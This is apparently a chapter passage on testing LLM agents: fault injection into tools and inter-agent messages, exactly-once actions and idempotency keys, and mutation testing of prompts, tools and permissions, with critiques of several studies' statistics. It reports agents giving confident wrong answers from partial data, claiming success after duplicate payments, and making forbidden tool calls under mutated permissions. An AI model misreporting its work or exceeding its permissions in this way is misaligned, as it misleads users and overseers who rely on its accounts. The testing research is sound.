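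TAI3's check is narrower because the model only compares the rewritten request with a statement of the original intent. For AgentRobustBench, GPT-5.4 rated 196 pairs of original and reworded texts from 1 to 5 for equivalence, and none scored below 3. But this audit covered only typos and paraphrases, which did the least damage, and not the misleading names and descriptions that caused the largest falls.

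Even a few unsolvable tasks would inflate the measured losses. If 5% of AgentPerturb's altered APEX-Agents tasks had no solution, a perfectly robust model with the average score of 70.3 would drop to about 66.8. That drop of 3.5 points is nearly a quarter of the observed fall. A single success by any model proves that a task is solvable, so a person checking for unsolvable tasks needs to attempt only the altered tasks that every model failed.

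## Injecting tool and communication faults while agents work

The alterations in the previous section are in place before the agent encounters them, but other problems arise while it works. The library's `renew_loan` tool might not respond, might return last month's due date, or might renew the loan and lose the connection before confirming it. Fault injection means causing such errors deliberately to see how a system handles them. Real errors might take a long time to occur, and testers could not repeat them exactly for a second agent.

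Chaos engineering is fault injection in a live system. It grew out of work at Netflix, where engineers caused controlled failures in the running service to check that it could withstand them. Researchers apply the same idea to agents, but in test environments, where an error such as a duplicate payment does no real harm.

### Visible errors and plausible wrong answers

An error message tells an agent that something has gone wrong, but a wrong result in the usual format does not. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured the difference with nine models and 400 tasks that used simulated tools. A chosen tool returned either an error or a well-formed but wrong result, and the fault either disappeared after one call or stayed. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. The table shows average recovery rates when the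 prompt warned that tools might fail:

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong result in the usual format | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Incomplete data are especially misleading. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported $32,000 instead of $48,750. Across four agents and 30 tasks, 38.3% of runs with partial data ended in a confident wrong answer. When the system refused permission to read a file, 15.3% of runs ended that way, and in 78.1% the agent gave no answer or reported that the data were unavailable.

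Kaynar and colleagues then varied only the tool's reply, keeping the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained partial data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal, so the content of the reply made much of the difference. They call the wrong answers fabrications, which is harsh when an agent has correctly added up the rows it received. Telling agents never to invent values reduced wrong answers overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data. The agent first has to detect that rows are missing, and sometimes nothing in the reply shows that they are.

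The remedy also depends on the fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run, then repeats it with one tool reply changed. Its 12 faults include tool errors, bad data, and attacks such as false tool descriptions. In one case, India's current population was replaced with the 2011 census figure, and three of five agents reported it as current even though the reply included the year. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from three cases in ten to all ten, but its success on stale data stayed at three or four in ten because a retry returns the same old data.

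### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines injected faults with repeated runs and reworded tasks. Its main score, R(k, ε, λ), is pass^k (success in all k runs) at rewording level ε and fault level λ.

At ε = 0.1, the benchmark replaces words with synonyms and changes date formats and the order of requirements. At ε = 0.2, it also adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. At λ = 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls go wrong. Half of these faults are timeouts and rate limits (refusals after too many requests), and the rest are incomplete replies, renamed fields and stale data.

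Two agents can complete the same task by different routes and describe it in different words, so comparing their texts would cause false alarms. Gupta therefore compares the final state of the system, and calls the rules for doing so action metamorphic relations. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and the flights cost 500 and 300. The cheaper flight should end up with a confirmed reservation in Bob's name, no matter how the tester words the request. A check that looks only at that reservation would also pass an agent that booked both flights.

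The experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in ReAct, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and in Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures. There were 480 runs per model and 320 more to compare types of fault.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Injected faults lowered reliability by 7.5% in ReAct and 10% in Reflexion. Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler scaffold, copes better, but ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

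The evidence for the ranking of fault types is even weaker. Each type had 80 runs, with five failures under rate limits, two under incomplete replies and one under timeouts. If rate limits and timeouts were equally harmful, their six failures would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. The paper also states that single-run success overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%, but its tables do not show such a gap. The largest difference between succeeding once and succeeding twice is 12.5 percentage points, in travel and shopping.

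### Faults at the MCP interface

Gupta chose the mix of faults by hand. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based theirs on problems that developers had reported. They studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools:

1. They collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects.
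2. GPT-4o sorted the reported failures by type and by whether they were permanent, temporary or intermittent. Two researchers labelled 117 of the discussions to check the method.
3. A program called MCP-Injector sits between the agent and its tools and injects faults in the same proportions. It can return an error, alter the reply slightly or heavily, return the wrong type of data, wait 30 seconds, or never reply.

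Explicit errors made up 71% of the injected faults, and 91% of all injected faults were permanent. The researchers ran 25 tasks with the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss in three scaffolds. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 10. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 when faults were injected.

The paper concludes that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" for these two models. Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap also existed without faults. The main comparison was the share of its fault-free score that each model kept under faults. The estimated difference was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Because scores under faults averaged only 40% of the fault-free scores, that interval is consistent with a large advantage for either model.

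The design also gave a better model little chance to outperform a weaker one. Most runs drew one permanent fault that affected every tool from the first call, and about two-thirds of the draws were explicit errors. An agent whose tools all return errors can at best report the problem, and the grading gave no credit for that. One agent scored 0 on every measure after explaining that the map search was unavailable and suggesting another approach. Another worked out unit conversions from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The scores therefore partly reflect which questions a model can answer without tools.

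Other experiments suggest that larger models handle faults somewhat better. Among six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. The models came from several developers, so they differed in more than size. Kaynar and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 reached the right answer despite a fault in 18.9% of runs at 8 billion parameters and 33.0% at 70 billion, but without fault-free scores for comparison, this may only reflect better general ability.

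Iannillo and colleagues suggest that the scaffold matters more than the model. LangChain's performance fell the least under faults, but the differences between scaffolds were at most barely significant, and one of the other scaffolds encountered more faults because it made many more tool calls.

### A payment with a lost confirmation

Faults do the most harm when a tool changes something. Suppose a reader owes the library a late fee. The agent sends the payment request and the payment service charges the card, but the reply is lost. The agent receives the same timeout it would if the request had never arrived.

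| Agent's next step | Reader pays if the charge went through | Reader pays if the request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | 8 | 4 |
| Assume that it worked | 4 | 0 |
| Look for the payment, and send again only if it is missing | 4 | 4 |

An agent that checks for an existing payment before retrying can still pay twice. If the original request is still on its way when the agent checks, the agent finds no payment and sends a second request, and both go through.

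*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, software releases and other work, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way. Across all the models, agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

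Waiting before checking helps if the delay has a known limit. With delays of up to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour before checking produced the right result in 84% of runs, and the runs took an average of 50 simulated minutes.

A better solution is to make the request idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. Setting a book's due date to 12 May is idempotent, but extending the loan by a week is not. A payment becomes idempotent if the agent attaches a unique key, such as `fee-1837`, and the service returns the original result whenever it receives that key again. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it for the second.

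### Why idempotency is not recovery

A key prevents a second charge, but the library may still not know whether the reader has paid. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this problem with alerts, support tickets and case records. For the late fee, the full method would work like this:

1. Before sending anything, the agent's software writes "`fee-1837`: in progress" in a ledger, a record that survives a crash.
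2. It sends the payment request with the key.
3. The service charges the card and stores the key.
4. The reply is lost, or the software crashes before recording it. The ledger still says "in progress".
5. After a restart, the software asks the service what happened to `fee-1837`, finds the payment, and marks the fee as paid. This step is called reconciliation.

Xu replayed 96 stored model responses through several versions of the software and injected faults at chosen moments. The table shows the results of 100 trials per version on Linux in which the action succeeded but the reply was lost or delayed:

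| Version | Action repeated | Outcome left uncertain | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No keys, ledger or reconciliation | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Keys and ledger | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Keys, ledger and reconciliation | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The simplest version repeated only 66 actions. The other 34 moved a case from one status to the next, so a second attempt failed because the case was no longer in the old status.

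The middle row depends on a design choice. If an action is marked as unfinished, this software reports it as uncertain and does not resend it. Li proves that resending the same key until an answer arrives leads to exactly one action, provided that the service returns the original result each time. Resending would then settle the outcome without a separate reconciliation step. Idempotency makes recovery safe, but the software must still resend the request or check whether the action happened. It also needs the original key after a crash, which is a reason to keep a ledger.

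The full version processed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if a record of the evidence had been saved, so when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The trials reused 24 cases and called no live model, so they test the software around an agent rather than the agent's decisions.

### Message faults between agents

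Some developers divide a task among several agents, whose messages to each other can also go wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested this with 100 web, office and programming tasks and three workflows:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
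- **Flat:** the sequential workflow, except that the worker also sends a copy of its evidence straight to the deciding agent.

The researchers dropped messages, delayed them, replaced them with old ones, removed part of their content or changed their meaning. In 15,882 runs with a fault, the flat workflow succeeded 53.0% of the time, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. Much of the flat workflow's advantage comes from the experiment's design, because faults in the worker's evidence affected only the route through the verifier and left the direct copy intact. When the fault came before the worker had sent any evidence, the workflows differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

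A lost message did less damage if the agents could get the information again. In 110 runs on website administration tasks with one model, a tool result was lost on its way back. The agents received a later result in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of those 82. All 28 runs without a later result failed. Switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%.

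A failure counted as silent if the faulty message caused no immediate error, rejection or stop. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The rate was 76.2% for messages with missing content and 26.3% for altered content, but zero for evidence that never arrived or missed its deadline. Some of these runs failed despite a correct answer because the grading could also require supporting evidence. In one Reddit task, the final answer was right but the message to the verifier lacked three required pieces of evidence.

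Zhou and colleagues then tried two protections on a smaller set of tasks. One resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. Of 106 failures, resending repaired 67.9% and checking the evidence repaired the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Using both raised success to 100% for every fault in these tasks.

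These protections work only if the replacement evidence is uncorrupted. When a fault corrupted just the first evidence message, using both protections in the sequential workflow raised success from 0 of 18 runs to 18 of 18. When the fault also corrupted the replacements, no runs succeeded. Sending a second copy of corrupted evidence does not help either, so an agent has to go back to the original source.

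### How closely injected faults match deployment

Timeouts, rate limits and incomplete replies are common in networked software, so the kinds of fault injected are mostly plausible. How often each kind occurs is much less certain, and this can change the result considerably. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents failed to recover from 18.6% of temporary faults that returned an error message and 72.3% of those that returned a wrong result. At those rates, the overall failure rate would be 24% if one fault in ten returned a wrong result and 45% if half did.

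None of the studies in this section took its fault rates from the logs of deployed agents. At the rate of 17.5% per call in *ReliabilityBench*, a task with five calls has a 62% chance of at least one fault, compared with 0.5% at a rate of one fault per thousand calls. A high rate is a reasonable way to collect failures quickly, but the resulting success rate does not predict how often agents would succeed in everyday use.

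The public reports that Iannillo and colleagues used are closer to practice, but developers mostly report faults they notice and can reproduce. A brief timeout or a wrong number that looks right may never reach a bug tracker. The researchers therefore describe their mix of faults as a stress test. Only nine of the 1,905 faults they injected were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment shows little about the short interruptions that retries can fix.

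The level at which testers inject a fault matters too. Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the underlying network in 3,600 runs, and 36% of these showed no detectable effect on the agents' messages. Corrupting network packets never led an agent to accept an altered message. The altered messages in their main experiment are therefore more likely to represent errors in the software that handles messages than in the network.

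Some real problems involve no faulty call. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways a workflow can go wrong, including two agents changing the same record in an uncontrolled order. Injecting one fault into one agent's run would not reveal that conflict.

A team that already runs an agent can estimate how often the agent recovers from faults by counting each kind of fault in its logs and weighting the measured recovery rates by those counts. Timeouts and refusals appear in the logs, but to count stale or incomplete replies, someone has to compare a sample of replies with the original data.

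## Mutating agents to judge their test suites

Testers inject faults to check whether an agent can handle them. They can also damage the agent itself to check whether its tests fail, which is the original purpose of mutation testing. Suppose a developer editing the library agent's prompt accidentally deletes the rule that readers with unpaid fees cannot renew a loan. If no test involves a reader who owes money, all the tests still pass, and the agent goes into use without the rule.

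Ordinary mutation tools would not make this mutant, because they change program code and the rule is a sentence in a prompt. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides systems built on language models into three layers: the surrounding code, the part that assembles prompts and passes work between agents, and the model. Ordinary tests still suit the surrounding code, but much of an agent's behaviour depends on the other two layers. A developer can break an agent by changing its prompt, tools, model, context or permissions, or by changing how agents hand work to each other.

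### AgentAssay's mutation operators

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes an open-source library for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change. It has 12 mutation operators in four classes:

| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a key word with a synonym; reorder the instructions; insert irrelevant text; delete an instruction |
| Tools | Remove a tool; reorder the list of tools; add misleading information to a description |
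| Model | Swap in a comparable model; use an older or weaker version |
| Context | Cut the text short; add irrelevant passages; reorder the passages |

The last three operators change the context, which is the text that accompanies a task, such as retrieved documents. They are therefore input mutations, although Bhardwaj uses them to judge tests. None of the 12 operators changes the logic that chooses the next step or passes work to another agent.

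If an agent is robust, replacing a word with a synonym or reordering the instructions would produce equivalent mutants, like MILE's shuffled examples.

### Three verdicts and a statistical kill rule

Because an agent's results vary between runs, AgentAssay uses three verdicts. The tester runs the agent many times on a task and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, if the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent passes.

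A test suite kills a mutant if at least one of these conditions holds on at least one task:

- The original and the mutant get different verdicts.
- Their success rates differ by a statistically significant amount and by at least a chosen minimum.
- Their outputs or steps differ significantly in distribution, for example because the mutant uses other tools.

The condition on verdicts has no significance test of its own, so a version can meet it by chance. Suppose the original agent succeeds 92% of the time, the required rate is 85%, and the tester runs each version 100 times. A version passes with 92 or more successes and is inconclusive with slightly fewer. An identical copy of the agent would therefore get a different verdict from the original about half the time and count as killed.

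Testing more tasks also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 50 tasks and a 5% false alarm rate on each, an identical copy of the agent has a 92% chance of triggering at least one. Bhardwaj corrects for this when combining the verdicts of a suite, but does not mention a correction for the kill rule.

The condition on outputs and steps has a different weakness. It can count a mutant as killed even when every task still passes, so a developer who checks only whether tasks pass would not notice the change.

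Wrongly presuming that mutants are equivalent can also inflate the score, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. AgentAssay presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated runs on a set of tasks show no significant difference from the original agent. If a suite kills 12 of 20 mutants, its score is 60%, but excluding five of the eight survivors as equivalent raises it to 80%. Wrong presumptions are most likely when there are few runs or when the tasks do not exercise the mutated part.

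### What the 7,605 trials tested

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, for a total of $227. Of these, 5,250 checked that the library could record and analyse runs. One of the seven experiments in this group, with 750 trials, is labelled "mutation analysis", but the paper reports only token counts, costs and response times for the group. It gives no mutation scores and describes experiments with deliberately worsened agents as still in preparation.

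The other main experiment compared ways of checking an agent for regressions, which are losses of quality after a change. One method compares "fingerprints", which are lists of 14 numbers describing a run, such as its length, its cost and how often the agent used each tool.

| Method | New runs per check | Saving in cost | Checks that reported a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | – | 0% |
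| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The agents succeeded in every run, so methods that measure only success had no drop to detect. This also explains the saving from the sequential test, which always stops after the same number of successes, here 22, when there are no failures. An agent that sometimes failed would need more runs, as in the earlier example, which took about 60 on average.

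Bhardwaj refers to the 86% figure as detection power, but the paper does not describe any change to the agents in this experiment. Without a known change, a tester cannot tell a correct detection from a false alarm. The repetitions also cannot all have used fresh runs, because the fixed method alone would have needed 25 repetitions of 100 runs for each of ten combinations of model and task. That is 25,000 runs, more than three times the total for the whole study.

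### What recorded traces can show

The full system needs no new runs because it analyses traces, the step-by-step records of earlier runs. A tester can use a trace to check which tools an agent used or whether an answer broke a rule, but not to find out what a mutated agent would have done. Suppose a trace shows the library agent calling `renew_loan` in its third step. If the tester removes that tool, the rest of the trace no longer applies, because the agent might apologise, try another tool or falsely report a renewal. Removing a tool that the agent never called can also change what the agent does, because the model reads the tool descriptions before it chooses.

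Bhardwaj lists mutation testing among the tests that can run on traces at no extra cost. A later table limits this to mutating the evaluator, the check that grades the agent's output. A tester could, for example, weaken the evaluator and grade the saved answers again, but that tests the grading rather than the agent. Bhardwaj also acknowledges that finding a regression requires new runs of the changed agent, so reusing the original agent's runs only halves the number of new runs. The 100% cost saving therefore does not apply to mutating an agent or checking a new version.

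The largest claimed saving also depends on an expensive baseline. In a hypothetical example, testing 50 tasks costs $750 with 100 runs each and $11.10 with AgentAssay, about 68 times less. But AgentAssay uses traces instead of new runs for 35 of the tasks. For the other 15, 100 runs each would cost $225, so the saving on those tasks is about twentyfold. Part of that saving comes from using a cheaper model in 14 of every 18 runs, on the assumption that the two models behave similarly.

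### A workflow with three agents

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) mutates the connections that AgentAssay leaves out. It represents a workflow as a graph of agents and tools with three kinds of connection: an agent may use a tool, must not use a tool, or may hand the conversation to another agent.

The main example is an airline customer service system taken from OpenAI's software kit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and has no tools. It can hand the conversation to an FAQ agent, which may use only `faq_lookup_tool`, or to a seat-booking agent, which may use only `update_seat`. Both can hand the conversation back. The graph therefore has two permissions, four restrictions and four hand-offs.

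The 14 operators produce 35 mutants of this workflow, each with one change:

| Part | Changes, with the number of mutants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-offs | Remove (4), redirect (4), reverse (0), add (3) | 11 |
| Tools | Remove a permission (2), redirect it to another tool (2), make a tool return errors or malformed data (4), rename a tool (2) | 10 |
| Restrictions | Turn a restriction into a permission (4), turn a permission into a restriction (2), remove a restriction (4) | 10 |
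| Agents | Remove an agent (2), swap two agents' instructions (0), clear an agent's instructions (2) | 4 |

Reversing a hand-off produces no mutants because every hand-off already has a counterpart in the other direction. Swapping instructions changes nothing because the two specialists have the same short instruction. The three added hand-offs are puzzling, since three agents allow only six hand-offs between different agents and four already exist, which leaves only two to add.

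### Coordination, outcome and safety

Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three criteria for killing a mutant:

| Criterion | A test kills the mutant if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The tools used, the blocked calls or the hand-offs differ from the original | Without its hand-off to the FAQ agent, the triage agent cannot pass on a question about baggage |
| Outcome | One version completes the task and the other does not, or the steps differ | The lookup tool returns an error, so the FAQ agent calls it but cannot answer |
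| Safety | An agent succeeds in calling a tool that the original workflow forbids it to use | The FAQ agent changes a passenger's seat |

Each test runs three times on the original agent and three times on the mutant. For the coordination and outcome criteria, a test kills the mutant if at least two of its three runs on the mutant differ from the original's usual behaviour.

Three runs give little protection against chance. If an unchanged agent takes its usual route in 70% of runs, there is about a 22% chance that at least two of three new runs differ from that route, which would be enough to kill an identical copy. Kahani and Bagherzadeh do not report a control experiment with identical copies. The safety criterion largely avoids this problem because the original workflow blocks every forbidden call, so chance variation cannot make one succeed.

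*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), a paper on testing software that enforces rules on agents, treats the share of surviving mutants as an upper bound on undetected defects, because some survivors are equivalent. This bound fails if tests can kill mutants by chance, because some faults will then look detected even though the tests cannot reliably detect them.

### Results for four test suites

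The experiment covered ten workflows with 49 agents and 47 tools. The operators could produce 1,873 mutants, but the researchers capped the number per operator, which left 1,084. They ran the agents 29,601 times, always with GPT-4.1 mini.

The tests come from the graph. Each agent, permission, restriction and hand-off is an obligation, something that a test should exercise. The customer-service workflow has 13 obligations, and the ten workflows together have 403. A language model writes one user request for each. The four suites differ only in which of these requests they include:

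| Suite | Requests included | Coordination | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | Those for the part of the workflow within two hand-offs of the first agent | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Random | 10% of all requests | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Task-success style | One to reach each agent and one to use one of its tools | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Reference | All | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

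Even the best of the three smaller suites missed more than a quarter of the coordination mutants and almost half of the safety mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh conclude that tests of task success miss many faults in permissions. But the smaller suites imitate common testing styles, and none is a real developer's test suite or a published benchmark.

### Why tests miss changed permissions

The developer-style suite killed every mutant with a removed tool permission, because an agent that loses a tool fails some of its ordinary tasks. Added permissions are harder to detect because ordinary tasks still succeed. An FAQ agent that can now change seats still answers questions about baggage correctly. A test exposes the fault only if the agent uses the new permission, so a good test has to prompt that use, for example by asking the FAQ agent to move a passenger to a window seat.

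Under the outcome criterion, the three smaller suites killed 49% to 62% of the mutants in which a restriction became a permission. They did worst on mutants in which a restriction was deleted, killing 19% to 28%.

That last result is hard to interpret, because the paper contradicts itself. According to its introduction, removing the restriction on `update_seat` gives the FAQ agent access to a forbidden action, but according to later passages, the tool stays unavailable because the agent still has no permission to use it. The results fit the later passages. None of the 126 mutants with a removed restriction made a forbidden call, compared with 116 of the 126 in which the restriction became a permission. The low scores for removed restrictions therefore probably show that the tests missed the loss of a safeguard, not actual violations. The safety scores are better evidence of missed violations,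 because they count only mutants that made a forbidden call.

### The reference suite's perfect score

The reference suite scores 1.000 by construction, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge. A mutant counts towards a score only if at least one request aimed at the mutated part of the workflow kills it. The reference suite contains all of these requests, so it kills every mutant that counts.

Under the coordination criterion, this rule leaves out 101 of the 1,084 mutants. Some may be equivalent, but others may be faults that the reference suite misses. Counting all 101 would lower the reference suite's score to 91% and the developer-style suite's to 65%.

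The reference suite is also about ten times as large as the random one, and the study does not compare suites of equal size. The random suite killed 40% of the safety mutants with 10% of the requests. If only one request could expose each mutant, the suite would have killed about 10% of them, so more than one request must have been able to expose many of the mutants.

### Exercising every part of a workflow

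*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) had already introduced the obligations as a measure of coverage. A request covers an obligation only if the record of the run shows the intended event. For a restriction, the record has to show a refusal or a blocked attempt, because if the agent merely never calls the tool, the test may not have challenged the restriction.

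A language model writes each request without naming the agent or tool, then revises it up to four times if the intended event does not occur. In one workflow, the goal was for an assistant to hand the conversation to a Spanish-speaking agent. The assistant answered the first three requests itself and handed over the fourth, which asked for a reply in Spanish or to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish.

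The requests left about 30% of the tool permissions uncovered. They covered 45 of 65 according to the paper's main text and 54 of 75 according to its abstract, but the ten workflows contain only 65 permissions. When given requests designed to elicit forbidden calls, the agents attempted such calls for 23 of the 248 restrictions.

These results make some of the later mutation scores surprising. The later study used the same workflows and model and could detect 62 of 63 mutants with a removed tool permission, but removing a tool should rarely change a run if the request never leads the agent to use it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh may have used better requests in the later study, or chance differences between runs may have produced some of the kills.

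AgentAssay measures coverage differently, as the geometric mean of five shares, which are the shares of tools, step sequences, states, extreme parameter values and models that the tests cover. Nobody knows how many step sequences are possible, so AgentAssay estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use to count species. If the tests produce ten different sequences, four once and two twice, the estimated total is 10 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 14, and the tests cover about 71% of sequences. Bhardwaj proposes that test suites with higher coverage detect more faults but reports no data on this. A similar claim about neuron coverage failed when researchers tested it.

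### How average pass rates hide a broken tool

Many developers compare an agent's average pass rate before and after a change. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) tested this approach with seven deliberate defects in an airline agent from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. It used one suite of 50 hand-written tasks and another of 90 tasks that a language model had generated from the agent's rules and tools. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. The hand-written suite detected none of the defects, and the generated suite detected one.

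Most defects could not have lowered the pass rate that much. If a defect affects b of the tasks that the agent used to pass, out of N tasks, it can lower the pass rate by at most b/N. Only seven of the hand-written tasks involved the tool for cancelling reservations, and the agent had passed three of them, so removing the tool could lower the pass rate by at most 3/50, or 6 percentage points. The agent did fail all three tasks without the tool, but its total number of passes rose from 25 to 27 because its results on other tasks happened to improve.

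The loss is visible when looking only at the seven affected tasks, but repeated runs showed that it was smaller than it first seemed. Yadav ran each task three more times with each agent. The original agent passed only three of its 21 attempts, and the agent without the tool passed none.

Deleting a rule sometimes made the agent better. The original agent applied a rule about cancellations within 24 hours too widely and refused valid requests. Without the rule, the agent's pass rate rose by 31 percentage points on the 13 affected tasks. A mutant can therefore differ clearly from the original without being worse.

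The detected defect made the agent transfer every user to a person. Checking only the final booking records did not reliably reveal it, because leaving the records unchanged was often the right result. A language model that read the conversations detected it. Yadav ran most tasks only once and usually tried one example of each kind of defect, so the number of detections could easily differ in another experiment. The limit of b/N does not depend on those detections, and a tester can calculate it before mutating anything.

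### Comparison with neural networks

Several ideas carried over from mutating neural networks. The operators imitate mistakes developers might make, and the kill rules have to allow for results that vary without any mutation. Agent mutants take much less work to make, because deleting a sentence from a prompt requires no retraining. Most of the work is in running the tests, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh needed about 27 agent runs per mutant.

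Most agent tasks have no fixed set of labels, so DeepMutation's method of counting killed classes does not work for them. The workflow study instead looks for changes in tools, hand-offs and forbidden calls, which also give a developer more information about what went wrong.

Panichella and Liem's doubts about realism apply less to agents, because people usually write the prompts, tool lists and permissions, and they do make mistakes such as deleting instructions or connecting the wrong tool. Judging which changes are small is still hard, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a rule.

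None of these studies shows that a suite with a higher agent mutation score detects more real faults. Bhardwaj offers a theoretical link:

P(suite detects a regression) ≥ τ · (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

Here τ is the mutation score, δ is the regression's effect on behaviour, and δ₀ is the average effect of one mutation. With a score of 0.8 and a regression as large as an average mutation, the probability is at least 51%. But the proof assumes the coupling effect, which Bhardwaj acknowledges nobody has confirmed for agents at scale. It also assumes that a suite detects a combined change if it would detect any part of that change alone. Yadav's results suggest this second assumption could fail when an update breaks one tool but also removes a rule the agent applied too widely, because the losses and gains could cancel out in the pass rate.

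Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite evidence from ordinary software that mutation scores reflect the ability to detect real faults, and Yadav modelled the seven defects on documented types of failure. Neither study compares mutants with real faults in agents. Ahmed and colleagues made that comparison for neural networks, using 86 real faults. Researchers could collect changes that broke real agents, and their fixes, and check whether test suites with higher mutation scores detect more of the breaking changes. The suites would need to be the same size, because a larger suite tends to both kill more mutants and find more faults.

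### Tests with traces and scripted models

Once a surviving mutant has revealed a gap, someone has to write the missing test. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe a way to do this that needs few or no calls to a real model. The researchers, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, combine three techniques:

- A trace records every model call and tool call.
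- A mock replaces the model and returns replies that the tester has written in advance.
- An assertion compares the trace with the expected steps and stops the test if they differ.

One test is for an agent that helps drivers. The mock supplies the start of the conversation, in which the agent asks for permission to diagnose the car, calls two tools and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the real model takes over. The test checks that the agent looks up available appointments and books the right one, whatever words it uses. To test another language, the tester only has to translate the driver's messages.

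Kohl and colleagues run such tests in three stages, first on each component alone, then on the connections between components, and finally on the whole system. If a stage fails, they stop before running the more resource-intensive tests. They report that this made faults easier to trace, but they did not measure the benefit. Tests of the driver agent covered 96% of its code, which has only 136 statements. As with code coverage for neural networks, we can learn little about the model's decisions from this figure.

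The choice of mock determines which mutants a test can kill. A fully scripted model gives the same replies whatever the prompt contains, so it cannot expose a deleted instruction or a weaker model. It can quickly expose a broken tool or a missing permission check, because the script can trigger the forbidden call every time instead of waiting for a real model to attempt it. For the library agent, a scripted test could check that the software blocks a renewal when the reader owes money. Testing whether the agent still follows the rule in its prompt would take repeated runs with the real model.
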